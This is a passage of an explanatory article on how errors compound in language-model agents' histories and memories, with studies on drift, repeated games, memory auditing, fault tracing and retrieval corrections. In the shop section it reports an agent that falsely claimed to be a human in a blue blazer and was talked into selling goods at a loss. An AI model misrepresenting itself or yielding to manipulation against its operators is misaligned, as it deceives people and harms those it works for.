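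Both the length of the history and the mistakes in it lowered accuracy. Even after a history without mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length affected larger models much less, and the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history without mistakes. But they too got worse as the history contained more mistakes. A possible explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

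Extended reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, and prompts to check earlier totals helped only some models, and only temporarily. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the agent doesn't need the older ones.

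Reasoning protects a model less when it has to work with the faulty material. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems. The problems were chosen because strong open models solved them only some of the time.

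| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two commercial models lost only two or three points, so this is mainly a weakness of smaller and older models. The open models still lost accuracy on most tasks when told that the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare solutions piece by piece, attempts made after seeing the wrong solution resembled it more than attempts made without it, so the models had kept parts of the approach even though they rejected the answer.

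When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solution, with the latest version in its context, its accuracy gradually declined. But a majority vote among separate attempts by the same model became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

How much of this happens in ordinary agent work is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled a model repeating its own mistakes. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it cannot do the task.

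### Evidence that drift can settle

Not every long conversation gets steadily worse. In a rewriting task by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, a model had to keep to a fixed format and a formal tone for eight turns while the user pressed for something chattier. At each turn they measured the divergence D, which compares the probabilities the model gave to possible next words with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

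change in D = a + bD

The loop gain, as defined above, is g = 1 + b. It was 0.04 for GPT-4.1, −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. A negative gain means that an unusually large divergence tends to be followed by an unusually small one.

Dongre and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of a force that pulls the models back towards a stable level. But if the divergence varied at random around a fixed level, with no link between turns, the line would have a slope of about −1 and the gain would be about 0. The results therefore suggest that little carried over from one turn to the next, but they don't show that anything corrected the models. Much of the fixed level may also be the permanent difference between a small model and GPT-4.1 rather than drift.

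Reminders of the original goal lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. With reminders, the 8B model's fitted gain was −1.44, which taken literally means swings that widen every turn, but eight turns are probably too few to estimate the gain reliably. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that drift must grow.

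### Five hundred rounds with the same partner

Simple games allow much longer runs. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. The researchers prompted the players to maximize total reward over the long run and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

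With no past rounds in view, the players cooperated less than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Seeing a round or two usually raised cooperation sharply. Beyond that point, Liu and colleagues count 10 combinations in which cooperation stayed at 95% or more however long the visible history. They count the other 18 as cases where a longer memory reduced cooperation, but the size of the fall varied enormously:

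| Model and game | 2 past rounds visible | 80 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, contributions to a shared pot | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% |

Here, refusing to cooperate with a partner who had just been selfish hurt the players by the standard they were given, although such a refusal is not in itself an error. In the trust game, Gemma's reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19 as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80.

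The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game, the experimenters kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated, and cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. When they paired a player who saw 2 rounds with one who saw 80, the player who saw 80 cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

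A longer memory could make a small bias grow instead of dying out. Suppose each selfish move in view raises a player's chance of making another by 2 percentage points per round. If players see the last 2 rounds, one selfish move leads to an average of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 more by the same player, and the selfish behavior dies out. If they see the last 80 rounds, it leads to 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 more, and the behavior spreads. This assumes that players respond to the number of selfish moves. If they respond to the share, each move has less effect per round in a longer history, and its total effect stays the same.

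A high gain can also turn a chance event early in a run into a lasting tendency, as with the songs in Hashemi and colleagues' populations of agents. For Llama 4 Scout in the shared-pot game, the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.2 percentage points with 2 rounds in view and 24 points with 80. The figure of 24 is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting.

Written reasoning often made matters worse in these games, although it helped with the running total. With 80 rounds in view, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in one game when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first. This was the most extreme case in a comparison that picked each model's hardest game, but the general tendency was the same. The effects probably differ because a model can work out a sum without using its earlier answers, but when it reasons about whether to trust a partner,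 it draws on the record of past rounds and finds reasons not to.

To test this explanation, the experimenters trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the shared-pot game. With 80 rounds in view, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and also rose in the three games not used for training. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate rather than to reason about long-term benefits.

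### A shop run by an agent

Records from real businesses are harder to interpret because nobody controls what happens. The best-known case is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where an agent ordered stock and set prices. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent lost money over time and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Mischievous employees also talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs ran that first phase with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

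Repeated losses of this kind do not require a loop. Each customer who asks for a bargain adds a new push (d in the formula), so an agent that gives in easily will keep losing money even if it remembers nothing. There would be a loop if earlier discounts in its records made the next one more likely.

The Decoder reports that the shop's weeks of negative margins largely ended in the second phase, after Anthropic switched to newer models, rebuilt the software and added a second agent as chief executive. With so many changes at once, the recovery can't show whether the feedback gain fell or the new models were harder to persuade. Replaying the same customer requests with and without the earlier sales in the context would distinguish between these explanations.

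## How can these errors be found and corrected in a running agent?

Anthropic changed several things about its shop at once, but an engineer has to change one thing at a time to find the cause of an agent's errors. This is practical because software can save the exact context of a decision and run the model on it again with a single memory, phrase or score changed.

### An audit, step by step

For the invoice agent, an audit could go as follows.

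1. State the correct behaviour in advance. Here, the agent should call the better tool first every night.
2. Change one input. The engineer takes saved contexts and adds a lesson, rewords an instruction, replaces another agent's answer or alters a stored score, leaving everything else as it was.
3. Prepare a neutral baseline from the same contexts, for example with an irrelevant note in place of the lesson.
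4. Repeat both versions many times and compare how often the agent picks the worse tool.
5. Let the loop run. Copies of the agent start from the same memory store, with and without the change, and write to their own stores for many simulated nights. The engineer measures the error rate at intervals.

The baseline is necessary because almost any edit can alter a model's output. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about long conversations that include pictures. When a record gave a wrong value, the assistant failed 45% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they only reordered the sentences of the same records, it failed 2%. In another test, the assistant failed 8% after they added two records that resembled the question but did not answer it. It failed the same share when the two added records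 bore little resemblance to the question, so the resemblance did no extra harm.

An agent can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose an agent's log gives strategy A a score of 0.9 and strategy B a score of 0.1, and the agent chooses A. It may be following the scores, preferring the name "A" or taking whichever record comes first. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these explanations by swapping the scores, moving each name and its score together to another place in the log, or renaming the strategies throughout. In its tests of language models, mainly GPT-6 Astra, swapping the scores changed decisions and moving the records did not, which is how a sensible agent should behave.

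An ordinary accuracy test can miss such differences. Xu and colleagues trained five pairs of small memory programs so that the two programs in each pair made the same choices from the original logs. After the records changed places, one program in each pair kept all its choices, while the other changed 54–80% of them.

Models also vary from one run to the next, so the audit has to subtract that variation:

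effect = disagreement between the two versions − average disagreement within a version

If answers to the original and altered contexts differ in 30% of comparisons, but answers from two runs on an identical context differ in 20%, the alteration accounts for the other 10 percentage points.

The first step is to define the correct behaviour, because a changed choice is not necessarily a worse one. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) makes this distinction for robots and calibrates its audit on cases with known answers. Text added to the prompt must also not give away the answer. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that if a label in the prompt corresponds to one correct answer, a better score may show only that the model can use the label.

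### How many runs are enough?

To tell an error rate of p₁ from one of p₂, each version needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The factor 7.85 reflects two common standards: a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 runs per version and 860 in all. Telling 5% from 20% takes only about 70 runs per version, but telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200.

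These figures assume independent runs. Repeating one night's decision 430 times gives a good estimate for that night but little information about other nights, so the runs should cover many different cases.

Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gave an agent 100 household tasks with and without a memory. With one kind of memory, the agent solved 11 tasks that it had failed without memory, and failed none that it had solved without memory. If memory made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 11 tasks, and the chance of the same version solving all of them would be 2 × 0.5¹¹, or about 0.1%. A hundred tasks were enough to detect this large effect, but not the differences of one or two tasks between kinds of memory.

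An engineer who tests for many biases will also get false alarms. With fourteen independent tests at the 5% significance level, one for each label in Chergui and colleagues' list, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. Repeating the test that raised a false alarm on fresh cases will usually show that it was false.

### Why one decision is not enough

In the loop formula, the next bias is g times the present bias plus a new push d. A test of a single decision measures only d. Suppose the invoice agent normally errs 5% of the time, a bad lesson adds 1 percentage point each night (d = 1), and the agent carries 90% of the existing bias into the next night (g = 0.9). The error rate is 6% after the first night and 14.6% after the thirtieth.

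The larger bias also takes fewer nights to detect. A one-night test needs about 8,200 nights per version, while a test at the thirtieth night needs about 150 separate runs per version, or about 4,400 nights. The runs have to be separate because nights in the same run share a memory store and so are not independent observations.

Some biases, such as lock-in to the worse of two agents or the return of a deleted rule, can appear only across several decisions.

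Planting one error and following it is a useful intermediate test. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 80% of the planted wrong values were still in memory at the end of the conversations, despite later updates. The planted values raised the failure rate over the control by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory held the right value, and by 10 points when another record or picture held it. The assistant's answers did not go back into its memory, so the test shows how long an error lasts but not whether it grows.

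### Tracing a wrong answer to the faulty step

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the engineer needs to know which step to repair. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory recording that a user had a new tennis racket from a sports store downtown. A later update changed this to a note about improving the user's game with a new racket and dropped the store. The system then could not identify where the racket came from. Improving the search would not have helped, because the update had removed the answer.

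Their software records every memory operation with its inputs and outputs, and links the operations into a graph. For each question the agent got wrong, a model uses the correct answer to find the original messages most likely to contain it, then follows that information from one operation to the next. It looks for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have made the agent's answer correct, assuming every later step worked. A second version searches the recorded operations by keyword instead of following the links.

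Deng and colleagues tested both versions on 160 failures from four memory systems, after people had identified the faulty operation in each failure. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4.

| Method | Right operation found | Tokens per failure | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log in one go | 18.8% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
| Follow the graph | 38.1% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |
| Search the operations | 46.3% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |

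Even the best method missed more than half the faults. People also find the task hard, and pairs of annotators disagreed on 3–46% of the cases they shared. Faults are also hard to trace in groups of agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *AgenTracer* that leading reasoning models generally identify the agent or step responsible for a fault less than 10% of the time.

Imperfect tracing can still guide repairs. Deng and colleagues used tracing to repair the memory system Mem0 over three rounds. In each round, they traced the failures from one long conversation and had a model rewrite only the prompts involved in the faulty operations. The score on seven other conversations rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. When the model rewrote prompts without tracing, the score fell to 44.73%.

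That comparison probably overstates the value of tracing. The untraced version had to rewrite all three of the system's prompts but was given only the final answering step. Besides the trace, the traced version received the messages that contained the answers. The result is good evidence against rewriting prompts without seeing the steps they control, but it comes from one memory system and one set of conversations.

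A deployed agent rarely has the correct answer to help it trace an error. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the model work backwards through its own memory from the question. The model lists the facts that the question requires and looks for each one in the records it has just read, then in records the search ranked lower, and then in earlier versions of the records. If a fact appears in none of them, the model attributes the error to the original writing step and rewrites the record from the conversation. The software accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory.

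On 1,711 questions, the procedure corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers (20.1%) and made 44 of the 1,244 right answers (3.5%) wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. If those two rates stayed the same, it would lower accuracy for any agent that was already right more than about 85% of the time.

The model found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases where the experimenters planted a wrong value, because the record seemed to support the answer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding errors stated consistently across a memory probably requires a signal from outside it. They discarded each repair before the next question, so their results don't show whether repairs help later answers or introduce new errors over time.

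### Deleting records

Removing a bad record may not remove its content, because deleting an original message leaves any paraphrases and summaries of it in place. In one test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. One version of Mem0 also copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. To undo a bad record, an engineer therefore needs a log of which memories came from which. A graph like the one in *MemTrace* could provide this.

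Many systems also delete records routinely to keep the store small. Reddy compared several deletion rules, using GPT-5 mini on household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation. The scoring rules kept records that were successful, specific and often used, and deleted those that were old, failed or repetitive. Every limited store held 50 records.

In a second test, the experimenter added three failed attempts at the same task after each real record, so 75% of the entries were noise. The table shows tasks solved out of 100 and the share of retrieved records that were relevant successes.

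| Deletion rule | Solved, clean | Solved, noisy | Relevant, clean | Relevant, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86 | 88 | – | – |
| Keep everything | 97.5 | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Delete the oldest | 96 | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Delete by score, fixed weights | 97.5 | 96 | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Delete by score, tuned weights | 96 | 97 | 16.9% | 16.6% |

The choice of rule for which records to keep made a large difference to what the agent retrieved when the records were noisy, but hardly mattered when they were clean. Deleting the oldest record did worst because it ignored quality, while keeping everything left many failed attempts that closely matched the new task.

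The number of tasks solved changed much less, ranging from 94 to 97, and these differences are too small to rank the rules after a single run of 100 tasks. The noise also suited the scoring rules because it consisted of labelled failures, which those rules penalise. Failures that a lenient grader had marked as successes would be harder to remove. If the records are clean, a simple limit on the size of the store seems sufficient.

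### A memory that brings back past failures

Chergui and colleagues changed what the agent retrieves instead of what it stores. In their second simulated network, one agent reduces radio bandwidth to save energy, and another controls the computing power that keeps delays low. Both consult a shared memory of past negotiations. It ranks each record by

score = similarity + 0.5 · exp(−5 · age) + 1 if the record is a past failure

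Similarity is keyword overlap, measured from 0 to 1. A failure is a negotiation that ended without agreement or led to a delay above the limit. The bonus is meant to counter confirmation bias, since agents that mostly read about successes may repeat old mistakes.

The age term as printed is probably a mistake. If age counts negotiations, the term falls from 0.5 to 0.003 after one negotiation, which hardly fits the "moderate half-life" the tutorial describes. The printed code instead divides the age by a decay factor. With a factor of 5, the term halves in about three and a half negotiations. A companion paper uses the same rate.

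Chergui and colleagues removed one term at a time. Without the similarity term, compliance with the delay limit fell by 42%. Without the age term, the agents adapted 28% more slowly to sudden shifts in traffic. Without the failure bonus, repeated violations and unresolved negotiations rose by 35%.

The tutorial gives no margins of error for these figures, and its main comparisons used only 30 to 50 trials. Reliably detecting a rise in repeated violations from 20% to 27% of trials, for example, would take about 570 trials per version.

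The abstract reports a fivefold reduction in delay and roughly 40% higher energy savings than agents without memory. In the detailed results, median energy savings were 12.5% without memory, 27.4% with ordinary memory and 38.3% with corrected memory. Corrected memory therefore saved about three times as much energy as no memory, and the 40% figure fits the comparison with ordinary memory. That comparison is more informative because it separates the effect of the correction from the effect of having a memory at all.

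A small example shows what the bonus does to the ranking. It uses the slower decay from the code.

| Record | Similarity | Age | Score without bonus | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success A | 0.9 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Success B | 0.8 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Failure C | 0.4 | 20 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| Failure D | 0.2 | 10 | 0.27 | 1.27 |

If the agent reads the top two records, the bonus replaces success B with failure C, although C is old and much less similar. If it reads the top three, two are failures. In the simulation, the correction lowered the number of successes retrieved per failure from 4.89 to 0.91, so failures made up 52% of what the agents read.

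Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, work out how large the bonus should be. The software draws records at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. A bonus of δ then multiplies each failure's weight by e^δ:

retrieved successes per failure = successes per failure without the bonus · e^(−δ)

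Without a bonus, the ratio in the test store was 9.91. A bonus of 1 lowers it to 3.6, and a bonus of 2.29 (ln 9.91) makes successes and failures equally common.

"Unbiased" here means balanced between successes and failures, although about 9% of the relevant records were failures. An agent that took a balanced sample at face value would conclude that half of all negotiations fail. The correction therefore replaces one bias with another, but the new one may suit this task better, because an agent looking for the lowest safe bandwidth needs to know which settings were too low, and only failures show that. It would suit the invoice agent badly, because that agent has to estimate how often a tool fails. A simple way to provide both enough failures to learn from and their true frequency is to retrieve a balanced set of examples and state the true counts beside them.

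A rule that deletes the oldest records can undo a correction made at retrieval, because the agent can't retrieve failures that the software has deleted, however large their bonus. If the agent reads five records and only one relevant failure remains, at least four of the five will be successes.

The companion paper reports a 12.7-fold reduction in bias compared with a memory that favours recent records. But its measure treats a balanced mix as ideal, which gives an advantage to a memory designed to produce that mix. The experiments also used a fixed decision rule instead of a language model, and both papers rely on simulated networks. It is unknown how a model on a real network would respond to the extra failures.

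### Choosing a correction

Corrections apply at different points in the agent's loop, and each has a limit. The last column gives the longest test among the experiments described so far.

| What it acts on | Examples | Main limit | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Storing only correct runs, deleting low-scoring records | Cannot recover what it discards | 2,392 tasks |
| Retrieval | A bonus for past failures | Someone has to choose the right mix | 50 simulated trials |
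| Context | Temporary guidance, reminders, filters | Has to identify what is relevant | 500 training tasks |
| Independence of checks | Checkers with unrelated errors, answers collected before discussion | Keeps errors that all the checkers share | 10 rounds of discussion |
| Outside verification | Running a query, looking up evidence | Covers only what the check can test | 1,534 questions |

Outside verification is the most useful correction where it is available, partly because it improves other corrections. For example, it supplies reliable grades for deciding what to store. Corrections to retrieval and context are easier to reverse because the original records remain.

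A long test does not always show how a bias changes over time. The storage experiments by Xiong and colleagues come closest to showing this, because they compared the agent's own records with correct ones as the memory grew. Most of the other long tests report only an average or a final score. The ten-round discussions show that, in a short test, delaying a bias can look the same as removing it.

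### What corrections cost

Some corrections save computing. In Reddy's experiments, agents with a limited memory took 37–55% fewer steps than agents without one, and the software had fewer records to search. Other corrections require more computing. Chergui and colleagues estimate that retrieving evidence both for and against a hypothesis doubles the retrieval work and the text the model has to read. The self-repair procedure in *MemDoctor* checks every answer, right or wrong, for up to three rounds.

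How long a correction takes determines where it can be used. Tracing a fault takes one to four minutes, which is acceptable for a nightly review but not while a customer is waiting. Requiring agents to challenge one another's proposals adds more messages before each decision. Lam and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between delay and safety for systems that check every memory before storing it. Neither paper measures the delay these challenges or checks add, so operators would have to time them on their own systems.

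Dabas and colleagues found that stricter filters can also make an assistant less personal, because they discard some relevant memories. A user might then have to repeat a dietary restriction that the assistant already had on file. Self-repair can similarly undo correct decisions. With *MemDoctor*, correct refusals to answer questions that the conversation had never covered fell by 4.3 points, because later rounds overturned some of them.

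The tutorial by Chergui and colleagues recommends running a single check only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose 2% of invoices are wrong, each mistake costs $50 to correct, and a check catches 80% of the mistakes. The check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80 per invoice. If it also flags 5% of the correct invoices, and each false alarm takes $4 of staff time, the saving falls to about $0.60, so the check is worth running if it costs less than that. If a mistake cost only $10, the check would save $0.16 per invoice, which is less than the roughly $0.20 spent on false alarms.
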